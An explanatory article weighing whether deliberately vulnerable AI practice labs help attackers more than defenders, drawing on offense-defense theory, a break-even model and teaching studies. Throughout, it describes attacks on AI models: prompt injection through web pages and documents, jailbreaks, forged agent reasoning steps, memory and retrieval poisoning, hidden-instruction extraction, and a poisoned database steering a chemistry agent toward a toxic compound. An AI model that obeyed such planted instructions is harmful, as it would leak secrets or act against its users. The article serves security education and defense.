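# Do deliberately vulnerable AI practice labs help attackers more than defenders?

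## What is a deliberately vulnerable AI practice lab?

A deliberately vulnerable AI practice lab is an AI application, such as a chatbot or an AI agent, that its makers have built with known security flaws so that people can learn by attacking it. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as an email account or a database, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Security specialists also call such labs "vulnerable by design". The learner usually runs a private copy of the lab on a laptop, breaks into it, and then studies what would have stopped the break-in. This is legal because learners attack only their own systems. People disagree about the labs because most are free for anyone to download, including intruders.

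### The web labs that came first

Deliberately vulnerable practice software is about two decades older than today's AI chatbots. In *OWASP WebGoat V2*, Curphey (2002) announced a test version of WebGoat, an insecure web application that Jeff Williams and Bruce Mayhew of Aspect Security had developed. Curphey reasoned that many people ran Linux or Windows at home, but very few had an internet bookstore to experiment on. Security staff also needed a target with known holes to check whether their scanning tools found them.

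WebGoat is a project of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security. Each lesson explains a flaw, has learners exploit it in an exercise and ends with ways to prevent it. OWASP warns learners never to look for flaws in other people's systems without permission. It says that claiming to be doing "security research" will not help them, because that is the first thing every hacker says. OWASP counts about 634,000 downloads of WebGoat.

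Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA), begun in December 2008, added adjustable security levels. RandomStorm's *Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) Documentation* (2010) describes three. The low level has no protection, the medium level imitates code that a developer tried and failed to secure, and the high level is meant to be secure. A button shows the source code at each level, so learners can compare the vulnerable version with the secure one. The documentation also tells users never to put DVWA on a live web server, because intruders would take it over.

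Teachers have built courses on that comparison. In Linköping University's *Web Security Lab* (2020), students attack the low setting and then explain in writing how the strictest setting, by then named "impossible", defeats the same attack. They have to say what the protective function does and why it works, not just name it. A student who attacks another group's copy without consent risks suspension from the university's computers.

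OWASP Juice Shop, a fake online store, is closer to a game. It has dozens of hacking challenges and a hidden score board, and finding the score board is one of the easy challenges. OWASP recommends it for training, for testing security tools and for capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which players break into prepared systems to find a hidden string that proves success. The store became partly an AI lab in May 2026, when OWASP (2026) released version 20, which removed an older chatbot and added three challenges that need a connected language model. In one, the player has to talk the shop's assistant into a discount of at least 50%, although its policy limits discounts to 10%.

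### What the AI labs contain

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, receives its owner's standing instructions, the user's question and any document it looks up as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in an AI application's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's or user's. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a teaching page from a web-security company, distinguishes direct injection, which the attacker types into the chat, from indirect injection, which is placed in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

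PortSwigger's labs put a live language model inside a website. The blogger yashfren counts four in *Walkthrough*. One gives the model more power than it needs, and another lets an attacker reach a vulnerable program through the model. In the third, the harmful instruction sits in text that another user wrote. In the fourth, the website trusts the model's output so much that a visitor's browser runs it as code.

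Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent is a narrower lab. Its entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms describes a sample chatbot that works in a written loop of thought, action and observation. The learner tries to forge a step in that loop so that the agent treats an attacker's text as part of its own record. The WithSecure Labs research behind it is also set in a bookstore, where a fictional assistant looks up orders and decides on refunds under strict rules.

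The AI Security Consortium's *AI Goat* most closely follows the web labs. It is an online store with an AI assistant and runs entirely on the learner's machine, using Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. It has nine guided labs and nine capture-the-flag challenges. In one kind of exercise, the learner plants false content in the documents the assistant consults, then watches the assistant repeat it as fact. The consortium maps the flaws to OWASP's list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, though its page gives the coverage as seven categories in one place and all ten in another.

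Agents that use tools, keep memories and delegate work to each other have more ways to fail. OpenA2A's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* covers many of them, with 19 agents and 12 categories of flaw, including false entries in an agent's memory and tampering with its tools. In OpenA2A's own trial with seven attacks, the weakest agent fell for 86% and the hardened one for none. The lab can run on a simulated model, which makes it cheap to run but less like a real product. It also promotes OpenA2A's defensive tools by pairing one with each kind of attack. The lab's audience may be small, since it had 21 downloads a week on the package registry npm, one of several ways to get it.

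Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* grew out of a course at the 2024 Black Hat security conference. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The 12 challenges include getting a chatbot to reveal a password file, extracting a secret word from its hidden instructions, and planting instructions in a mock web page. Several are jailbreaks in which the learner steers the model over many turns toward giving dangerous instructions. Microsoft turns the safety filters off for the easy versions and adds guardrails, which check the model's inputs and outputs, for the harder ones. Unlike AI Goat, these labs connect to a commercial model, such as GPT-4o, through the learner's own account.

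Commercial trainers also offer these labs. PentesterLab's *AI Security* course has 58 exercises, and in the easiest the learner only has to ask an unprotected model for its secret. Public games such as Gandalf, in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, offer much the same exercise but run on a company's servers.

### One exercise from start to finish

*Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, a course exercise of four to five hours, shows how the parts fit together. The learner first builds a small assistant that can summarize web pages. Its hidden instructions contain a fake secret. It also has two tools, one for sending email and one for deleting records, but both are harmless stand-ins that only print a message when the model calls them.

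The flaw is that the assistant treats outside text as if it came from someone with authority. In the central part of the exercise, the learner puts an instruction in a web page and then asks the assistant for an ordinary summary of the page. The attack has worked if the fake secret appears in the reply, or if the program prints that the assistant tried to delete a record the user never mentioned. In a real product, these results would mean a leaked credential or lost data.

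The learner then enables defenses one layer at a time. These remove the secret from the hidden instructions, limit the assistant to an approved list of tools, and require a person to confirm any destructive action. Further layers label outside text as untrusted, clean the output and cap spending. The learner then repeats every attack, records which layer, if any, stopped it, and turns each attack that originally worked into an automatic test. Attack quality counts for a quarter of the grade, and most of the rest depends on the defense and an honest account of what still gets through.

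According to the grading notes, "Being unable to fully stop prompt injection is the expected result." That would be strange in a web lab such as DVWA, where a student who exploits a database flaw can then read the code that fixes it. No one has an equivalent fix for prompt injection, but the student can limit what the assistant is able to do so that a successful injection achieves little.

OpenA2A demonstrates the same point by running one agent's code twice, with and without a control on the actions the agent may take. The planted instruction gets through both times and the agent tries to send data out, but it succeeds only without the control. OpenA2A notes that the control blocked only that action, and that the agent could still leak information in its chat replies.

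### Labs, solutions, exploit code and attack tools

Arguments about releasing "hacking material" often merge four things that differ in how closely they fit a real target.

| What someone publishes | What it contains | How specific it is to a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Practice lab | An invented application with planted flaws | Low: the store does not exist, though real products may use the same model |
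| Written solution | The steps that solve one lab | Very low for the exact steps; the method may carry over |
| Exploit code for a real product | Working code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw | High, until users have the fix |
| Automated attack tool | Software that runs many attacks | None built in: the user chooses the target |

Written solutions go out of date quickly. OWASP's *Challenge solutions* for Juice Shop are for a particular version running on the reader's own computer, and some older guides no longer work with the 2026 release. OWASP calls solutions a last resort in *Challenge hunting*, because people learn more by working from hints. In AI labs, a model's replies also vary, so PortSwigger tells learners that they may have to rephrase even a tested solution. The knowledge a reader can apply to a real system is therefore mostly an understanding of the method.

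Exploit code for a real product can be used against that product until the flaw is fixed, whereas a solution to AI Goat works only on AI Goat. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how text hidden in a PDF or a payment reference could make a real bank's AI chatbot run code in a customer's browser. A customer who merely asked for the month's transactions could lose control of the banking session. The researchers wrote code to prove it, told the bank, and published after the bank had fixed the flaw. Telling a product's maker about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing is called coordinated disclosure. Such findings are not rare. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists flaws from August 2025 in several coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Google Jules.

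An offensive security tool is software that carries out attacks. Its makers publish it for authorized testing, but anyone can use it. When AI agents plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion, the tool is an agentic offensive framework. Both kinds save labor and work against any system the user can reach, so they are harder to judge than a lab that contains only its own target.

One download may include more than the lab itself. Microsoft's repository includes notebooks that solve some of its challenges with PyRIT, the company's automated testing tool, so users get the lab, the solutions and the tool together. OpenA2A bundles an attack tool called HackMyAgent, which accepts any web address as its target. If either release helped an intruder, it would matter a good deal whether the help came from the practice target or from the accompanying tool.

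### Two meanings of a frontier-model attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The term "a frontier-model attack" can mean two nearly opposite things.

In one sense of the term, the AI product is the target. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable* (2025) describes an attack on ChemCrow, an agent that plans chemical syntheses. The researchers placed a malicious paper in a database it consulted, and ChemCrow replaced a harmless compound in its plan with a toxic one. Prompt-injection labs teach this kind of attack.

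In the other sense of the term, the AI does the attacking, and the target may be an ordinary website with no AI in it. TrustedSec gave locally run models a single tool for sending web requests and had them attack Juice Shop. Those were not frontier models, but TrustedSec cites a survey in which most studies of AI hacking used GPT-4 or similar cloud-hosted systems. This kind of lab tests the AI, and the person running it may need no skill at prompt injection.

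The two senses can overlap. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* training series, for example, shows how to automate attacks by having one model converse with another until the attack succeeds. Still, we can infer little about one sense from evidence about the other, because learning to trick a shop's chatbot doesn't teach someone to direct an AI through a company's network.

### The case for public labs and the case against

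People who publish labs argue that defenders need practice more than attackers do. According to the AI Security Consortium, most teams that build LLM products have never tested them for attacks such as prompt injection, and reading about an attack is no substitute for performing one. On this view, a lab gives attackers little marginal uplift, meaning ability beyond what they could get from other sources, because they can already find techniques online and are willing to practice on real systems, an option law-abiding developers don't have. The argument against labs is that a private copy gives attackers unlimited attempts, with hints and no risk of getting caught, and they can skip the lesson on defense. Much depends on skill transfer, the degree to which ability gained in a lab works on real systems. If transfer is high, labs train intruders as well as testers, and intruders might gain more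 because prompt injection has no complete fix. That would shift the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, toward attack. Recorded incidents do not yet settle the question. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running, although few cases are on record. OpenA2A says its lab uses the same attacks that real agents encounter on the web, which gives defenders and attackers equally good reason to practice there.

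## How would one tell whether a lab helps attackers more?

A lab helps attackers more if the harm it adds is greater than the harm it prevents. Download counts measure neither, because people would have learned much of the same material elsewhere. The useful comparison is between a world with the lab and one without it, separately for attackers and defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, made this kind of comparison for published research. In 2019, OpenAI had held back GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics argued, as people do in computer security, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe examined when those arguments hold.

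### What publication gives each side

Their first factor on the attackers' side is "counterfactual possession", or whether attackers would have had the knowledge without the publication. They might have worked it out themselves or got it from each other. The second is whether attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge, which requires them to come across the material, understand it, and have whatever else the attack needs.

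Together these imply that publication most helps people with a middling level of skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing ready-made exploit code extends the zone to "script kiddies", who run attacks they don't understand. A practice lab probably also extends it to less skilled people, since hints and lessons make the material easier to absorb, but the learner still has to adapt the method to a real target. An experienced intruder has little to gain from a beginner's lab. Someone who can program a little but has never attacked a chatbot would probably gain more, and that description also fits many of the developers the labs are meant for.

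The same two factors apply to defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe add three more: how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute to everyone who needs it. Publication can also alert defenders to the problem, though this helps little if they already know about it.

Researchers often argue that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this out of the calculation and want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This matters for labs because so many exist that one more adds almost nothing, while all of them together add a good deal. Marginal uplift can therefore mean what one lab adds to the existing labs, or what labs as a group add to articles, courses and practice on real systems. The first meaning is the right one for a maker deciding whether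 to release another beginner's lab, but judging the practice of publishing labs requires the second.

### Why the norms of computer security may not carry over

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would also have had a fair chance of finding the flaw without its publication.

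In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing such flaws was normal, but locksmiths thought it was irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the locks. In one of their examples, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This exploits people's reliance on voices to recognize each other, which no one can patch. They also had little faith in software that detects AI output, since attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

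That argument is mostly about attackers using AI against people and institutions. In most AI practice labs, the AI is the target, and an AI product is software that its maker can update. So the pessimistic conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them either.

### Does prompt injection have a fix?

Among older attacks, prompt injection most resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which stop the database from treating the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never have such a remedy, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data. OpenAI, despite its commercial interest in saying otherwise, agrees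 in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

So far this looks like the master keys, except that a partial fix can spread very quickly, because a company that hosts its own model can strengthen it once for every customer. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded against it.

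Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, show that such fixes are only partial. At Google DeepMind, they built an attacker from a team of AI agents that try out injections and share notes on what works. In 100 invented scenarios, they tested whether a planted instruction could make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The attacker succeeded reliably, even against models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, and it did better when built on more capable models. The researchers had switched off the protections that surround Gemini in real products, so the result applies only to the models themselves. Models with downloadable weights were especially vulnerable. A central fix also spreads worst among these models, because every user runs a separate copy.

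Developers can also limit what a successful injection achieves. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses against attacks that adapt to them. One purpose-built filter stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Some defenses still gave protection, especially those built into the design of the whole system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split among nine set-ups, tested with over 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked replies before the user saw them prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, that test was about keeping secrets, and a program can spot a known secret in a reply more easily than it can recognize a wrong bank transfer.

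Measures like these work only if each developer knows to build them in. David C has met many security professionals who assume that prompt injection is like SQL injection, and he lists developer awareness as the first remedy. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the best argument for labs is that many defenders don't yet have this knowledge and can put it to use. This argument favors labs that teach redesign over labs that stop at the successful attack. But teaching developers may not reduce attacks quickly. SQL injection had a complete remedy, yet attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described.

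### When both sides get better

A public lab can raise skill on both sides at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a product's developers don't yet know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is:

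A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each search for them at random. If each side finds one, attackers can expect to have 0.9 flaws that defenders missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Equal growth in effort therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

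The answer depends on whether defenders can eventually find and fix every vulnerability, which may be possible in ordinary software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Work with an earlier Claude model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and expects defenders to find them all.

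The number of possible attacks on a language model may not be finite. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that repeated testing and repair will eventually cover any fixed, finite set of attacks, provided that each unrepaired attack always has some minimum chance of being found and that repairs work and last. With a thousand possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round (invented figures), the paper's formula guarantees 95% confidence of full coverage after about 990 rounds. But the set can grow, for instance when a model accepts longer inputs. Defenders then still fix each attack eventually, though there may never be a time when all of them are fixed.

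The assumptions about discovery and repair can also fail. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large set of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

This suggests that a lab should teach developers to focus on the actions an agent can take. An attacker can phrase an injection in endless ways, so defenders who try to block phrasings may never reach the part of the curve that favors them. But the possible actions, such as sending email or deleting records, are usually few enough for a developer to review them all.

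Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, in which both sides commit all their resources at once. They suspected that more rounds would not change the pattern but had not explored this in depth. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who respond, and finds that each unit of defensive AI investment is less effective as the attacker's AI adapts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question.

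### A break-even model

Suppose L people use a lab and a share m of them are malicious. Let h be the harm that a fully trained attacker does, and let u_a be the marginal uplift to attackers, meaning the fraction of a fully trained attacker's ability that comes from the lab. The lab then adds harm of m·L·h·u_a.

Of the other learners, a share d go on to do defensive work. Let b be the benefit from each fully trained defender, measured as harm prevented, and u_d the marginal uplift to defenders. The lab then prevents harm of (1 − m)·L·d·b·u_d. The two amounts are equal when:

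m / (1 − m) = d·b·u_d / (h·u_a)

If the malicious share exceeds this break-even value, the lab does more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors affect the values in the formula. Both u_a and u_d depend on what each side already knows and can absorb, while b depends largely on whether a fix exists and how far it spreads.

This example uses invented numbers because no one has measured all of these quantities. It assumes that a fifth of the non-malicious learners do defensive work (d = 0.2), that one attacker does 50 times as much harm as one defender prevents (h/b = 50), and that both gain equally from the lab. The right-hand side is then 0.2/50, or 0.004, so the lab's harm equals its benefit when about 0.4% of learners are malicious. Among 10,000 learners, that would be 40 attackers and 1,992 defenders.

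Now suppose that attackers gain only a tenth as much as defenders, perhaps because they already knew most of the material. Break-even rises to about 3.8%, or one learner in 26. Other changes move it just as easily:

| Invented case | d | h/b | u_a/u_d | Break-even malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal uplift | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Attackers gain a tenth as much as defenders | 0.2 | 50 | 0.1 | 3.8% |
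| Defenders gain a tenth as much as attackers | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.04% |
| Four times as many learners do defensive work | 0.8 | 50 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Each attacker does five times as much harm | 0.2 | 250 | 1 | 0.08% |

Knowing how many learners are malicious therefore does little to settle whether a lab helps attackers more. If a survey found that 1% of a lab's learners were malicious, the lab would do about two and a half times as much harm as good in the first case, but about four times as much good as harm in the second. The total number of learners drops out of the formula, so WebGoat's 634,000 downloads make its net effect larger but don't determine whether that effect is good or bad.

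Even well-measured misuse rates give only m. Uplift is harder to measure, but researchers could estimate it by randomly assigning learners to a lab or to the best free reading on the same subject, then giving everyone an unfamiliar AI application to attack and another to secure. The difference between the groups would approximate u_a on the attack task and u_d on the defense task. The ratio h/b is the hardest to estimate, because a break-in that a defender prevented usually leaves no record.

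### What the model leaves out

The formula uses averages, and a few people may do most of the harm. Suppose one malicious learner in a thousand does 2,000 times as much damage as each of the others. With the first case's other numbers, the average harm per attacker triples and the break-even point falls from 0.4% to about 0.13%. A survey of a few hundred trainees would almost certainly miss such a person.

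How much this matters depends on who the rare attackers are. If they are already experts, they learn nothing from the lab and break-even stays near 0.4%. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning only from the most capable attackers, since many wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. The learners to worry about are those with serious intentions and moderate skill.

The calculation also leaves out time. A learner can attack a real product on the day the course ends, whereas a defender has to get a change approved, tested and deployed. *The Adversarial Discount* makes the same point about AI in security generally, arguing that attackers adapt in real time while defenders must keep systems running and compatible as they change them. If skills from a lab stay current for two years and the defense takes one year to deploy, b halves and break-even in the first case drops to 0.2%. In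 *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, assuming that they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

The model also counts each learner once, which works for people but not for software. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that software often costs very little to copy. If a learner turns a lab's lessons into an automated tool, or an AI agent practices in the lab itself, one entry in m can stand for thousands of attackers. In OpenAI's comparison on one set of scenarios, the automated attacker GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human testers did so in 13%.

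Copying can spread defenses in the same way. OpenAI put what GPT-Red found into a model that all its customers use, and kept GPT-Red private to keep it from attackers. Once a public lab is released, its maker can no longer share the defense without also sharing the attack.

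## Does learning to attack make better defenders?

Teachers of computer security were arguing about this long before there were AI chatbots to attack. In *Is Attack Better Than Defense?*, Mink and Freiling (2006) claimed that teaching offensive methods produces better security professionals than teaching defensive techniques alone. They reported good experiences with a university curriculum that emphasized attack techniques, and proposed an experiment to test the claim. Few people object to showing students some attacks, but they disagree about whether students who spend their time breaking systems get better at protecting them than students who spend the same time on protection.

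The answer affects u_d, the defender's gain in the break-even formula, and how much attack practice a lab needs. If people learn defense as well from defensive exercises as from attacking, a lab's maker could leave out much of what helps intruders without teaching defenders much less.

### A three-day experiment

Mink ran the experiment at RWTH Aachen University in March 2007 and reported it in a doctoral thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009) ("Comparison of approaches for the education in information security"). More than 100 people applied for a three-day course, and Mink accepted about 42. Mink used a written test to divide them into those with little prior knowledge and those with much, then randomly assigned students from each group to an offensive or a defensive version of the course. The students did not know that there were two versions or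 that they were in a study. Both versions had the same lectures, on subjects such as network security, web applications and malware, but different practical exercises.

In the final test, each student took over as administrator of a company's Linux computer. Mink had planted 12 security holes and configuration errors on it, and the students had to find and repair as many as they could. Three further tasks brought the maximum to 15 points. This was a sensible test of the claim because the students did a defender's job and earned no points for breaking in.

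| Measure | Offensive course | Defensive course |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test, all students (maximum 15) | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| Practical test, little prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| Practical test, much prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| Written test, before and after (maximum 41) | 19.6, then 28.2 | 19.9, then 25.5 |
| Students who considered their own computer insecure | 36% | 14% |

The offensive group finished 0.41 points ahead on the practical test. If the two courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 53% of the time (p = .529). Mink's confidence intervals imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.9 points in favor of defense to 1.7 points in favor of offense. The gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Mink would have needed around 400 students in each course, instead of about 21, to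 have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

Mink describes a tendency in favor of offense that is too weak to support a conclusion. For the practical test, even "tendency" overstates the result. The offensive course's lead came entirely from students who already knew a lot, and that pattern could also easily be chance (p = .489). If it were real, it would matter for practice labs, since many are for beginners.

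The offensive group gained more on the written test, 8.6 points against about 5.5 for the defensive group, but Mink had chosen the practical test as the main measure and tested only that result for significance. The written questions may also have suited the offensive group. One of the hardest was which program someone could use to flood a server with traffic from many computers, which a student is more likely to learn in a course on attacking.

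When searching the computer, students from the offensive course tended to look first for malicious software, while those from the defensive course checked earlier for weak passwords and open network ports. Mink suspects that the offensive group had a better sense of the real threats. This is plausible, though an administrator has to deal with weak passwords too.

### How far to trust the result

The defensive course ran first and had the worst technical problems. Its virtual machines crashed and filled the disks, so lectures started late, and the teachers had to shorten exercises and skip some discussions of the solutions. By the second week they knew how to avoid most of these problems and had already given every lecture once. The teachers were also the researchers and had hypothesized that the offensive group would do better, although the same person taught each topic in both courses. The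 offensive group led by less than half a point, even though all of these faults favored it.

Another fault probably made the courses look more alike than they should have. Mink found it hard to separate offensive from defensive exercises, because administrators use many attack techniques themselves. For instance, they run password crackers to find users with weak passwords. Mink concluded that neither course was clearly offensive or defensive. Courses that differed more clearly might have produced a larger difference in results, in either direction.

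Mink ran a revised study in Mannheim and Aachen in 2008. This time only the offensive students used password crackers, while the defensive students spent longer on password rules. Mink left the results for a separate paper and warned that the two runs could not be compared directly because the design had changed.

Even taken at face value, the 2007 figures would change the break-even calculation only a little. The offensive group gained about one and a half times as much on the written test. In the invented base case, the lab does more harm than good if more than 0.4% of learners are malicious. Multiplying u_d by 1.5 raises that threshold to 0.6%. This assumes that attackers get nothing extra from a course in attacking, which is hard to believe.

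### Do the two skills go together?

Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015) studied whether the same students are good at both attack and defense, rather than comparing ways of teaching as Mink did. Their paper, *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, used data from 75 students in an introductory security class at New York University.

In the first week, each student wrote a small program that controlled access to a file. The program had to stop anyone without permission from reading, overwriting or adding to the file. It also had to allow everything else and run efficiently, so a student could not succeed by blocking every request. In the second week, the students received everyone's programs and wrote attacks to get past as many as possible.

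After discarding any attack that reported success against the instructor's correct version, the researchers ran all 325 valid attack files against each of the 61 working defenses, for a total of 19,825 trials. A student's attack score was the share of defenses the student broke, and it ranged from 23% to 92%. A student's defense score was the share of attackers who failed to break that student's program.

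Students who wrote good defenses also tended to write good attacks, but the reverse was not reliably true. Although a correlation normally runs both ways, this pattern makes sense if most strong defenders were also strong attackers, while the strong attackers included both good and poor defenders. Hooshangi and colleagues show the pattern in a scatter plot but give no correlation coefficient for it, so its strength is hard to judge.

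They suggest that students may benefit more from an emphasis on defense than on offense. That is a reasonable guess, but the same pattern would appear if knowing how to attack were necessary but not sufficient for good defense. In that case, it would be a mistake to drop the attacks or to teach only attacks.

General programming ability could also explain much of it. Some students mistakenly stored the permissions for all files in one shared place instead of separately for each file. Those who avoided this error also avoided simple mistakes elsewhere in their programs. A careful programmer will probably do well at both halves of the assignment, whatever the teacher emphasizes. Since everyone wrote the defense first, the class offers no evidence on which order works better. Hooshangi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

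The most useful result for lab makers may be that students who broke their own programs had usually written very poor defenses, and their attacks were also the weakest in the class. The best attacks exploited a hidden assumption that many defenses shared, such as that a user would only ever have one file open. A learner who breaks into a home-made chatbot may therefore have shown mainly that the chatbot was weak. Similarly, someone who captures a flag can probably solve that challenge, but this is rather poor evidence that they could secure a product.

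### The argument for starting with offense

In *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, Kranch (2019), of the United States Military Academy, recommends teaching offense even in programs meant only to train defenders. Kranch argues that the offensive and defensive approaches teach nearly the same concepts and that offense keeps students more interested.

To compare what offensive and defensive teaching cover, Kranch took 135 core concepts from three published frameworks and set aside 19, such as law and communication skills, that a teacher could add to any course. Defensive teaching covers 95% of the remaining 116 concepts, and offensive teaching covers 89%. They share 97 concepts, while 13 are covered only by defensive teaching and 6 only by offensive teaching.

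The concepts that only one side covers differ in kind, even though those totals make the two look interchangeable. All six offensive-only concepts concern devising or carrying out attacks. The 13 defensive-only concepts include devising a defense, designing secure protocols, analyzing incidents and building security into the whole development process. Developers of AI products need these defensive skills because they have to design around prompt injection instead of patching it. By Kranch's count, a student who took only the offensive course would miss them.

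The argument about motivation is stronger. When a defender succeeds, nothing happens, so there is little to celebrate. Beginners in defensive competitions also often face professional attackers. At the 2017 US national collegiate championship, every team repeatedly lost at least two of its twelve services, and one repeatedly lost all twelve. Kranch thinks such defeats discourage students, whereas attackers expect to fail many times and then enjoy a success. In 2017, Kranch's undergraduates entered a contest in which teams both attacked and defended. By the time the students had working attacks, the best teams had fixed the flaws, but the students could still break into weaker teams' systems and counted even one flag as a victory.

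These examples may reflect badly matched opponents more than defense itself. A beginner attacking a professionally defended network would also have a miserable time. AI labs can give defenders small victories too, as when learners add a protection to an assistant and watch a previously successful attack fail.

Kranch also cites a review of 24 studies in which game elements made students more engaged. That supports turning lessons into games, but teachers can do this with defense lessons too. Kranch did not test any learners, and wrote that no earlier research had compared offensive and defensive teaching, although Mink's thesis had done so ten years earlier.

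Motivation could still affect the balance between attackers and defenders. If attack games attract many developers who would never sign up for a course on defense, a smaller share of learners will be malicious. But the games may appeal just as much to would-be intruders, in which case the share would stay the same. Kranch's argument is about students already in a security program, so it doesn't show which happens when anyone can download a lab.

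### What AI courses have measured

The studies by Mink and by Hooshangi and colleagues involved conventional software, but AI courses now use similar exercises. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University offered twice in 2024. Students first build applications on top of language models, then break into vulnerable ones, and finally use models for security work such as analyzing suspicious code.

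One exercise starts with an agent that answers questions about a database but can also delete data if a user asks. Students then work with a safer version that can run only one fixed kind of lookup and rejects usernames containing anything except letters and digits. In a later exercise, a false entry in a document makes another agent run a command on its computer, because the agent doesn't check what it retrieves or limit the commands it will run. Students also try PortSwigger's labs and practice getting models to reveal their hidden instructions.

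This is close to what the evidence on prompt injection favors, since the first exercise shows students how to remove dangerous powers from an agent instead of telling it not to misuse them. Feng and Baker-Robinson say that students develop a deeper awareness of LLM security by compromising the applications, but their paper gives no test scores to support this and refers readers to a recorded talk for the course's results. The paper shows that a university can teach the subject this way, but not how much the students learned or whether a defensive course would have taught them as much.

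Frazier and Damevski (2026), in *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, did run a comparison, but of a different kind of exercise, in which students reviewed code with ordinary software flaws and did not attack anything. The researchers used a language model to plant security flaws in code that students had written for their final projects. The 71 participants, from two undergraduate courses, reviewed either their own altered code or a textbook example of the same type of flaw. An instructor had picked out the most plausible examples beforehand.

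Frazier and Damevski had expected students to understand flaws better when shown them in their own code rather than in a textbook example. They asked students to rate statements about their understanding, confidence and interest on a five-point scale. None of the six questions about learning showed a significant difference. Students who saw the textbook example rated their understanding slightly higher, at 4.40 against 4.27, and their confidence too. Those who saw their own code felt more able to fix the flaw, at 3.98 against 3.73, but that difference was not significant either.

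The one significant result was that students who saw their own code reported less confusion (1.93 against 2.37). The difference may be real, and some students wrote that the exercise made them think differently about their code. But the survey had twelve questions. If every true difference were zero and the answers were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

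More importantly, Frazier and Damevski surveyed students about what they thought they had learned, but did not ask them to find or repair a flaw in unfamiliar code. Someone can feel confident after a clear example and still miss the same mistake at work.

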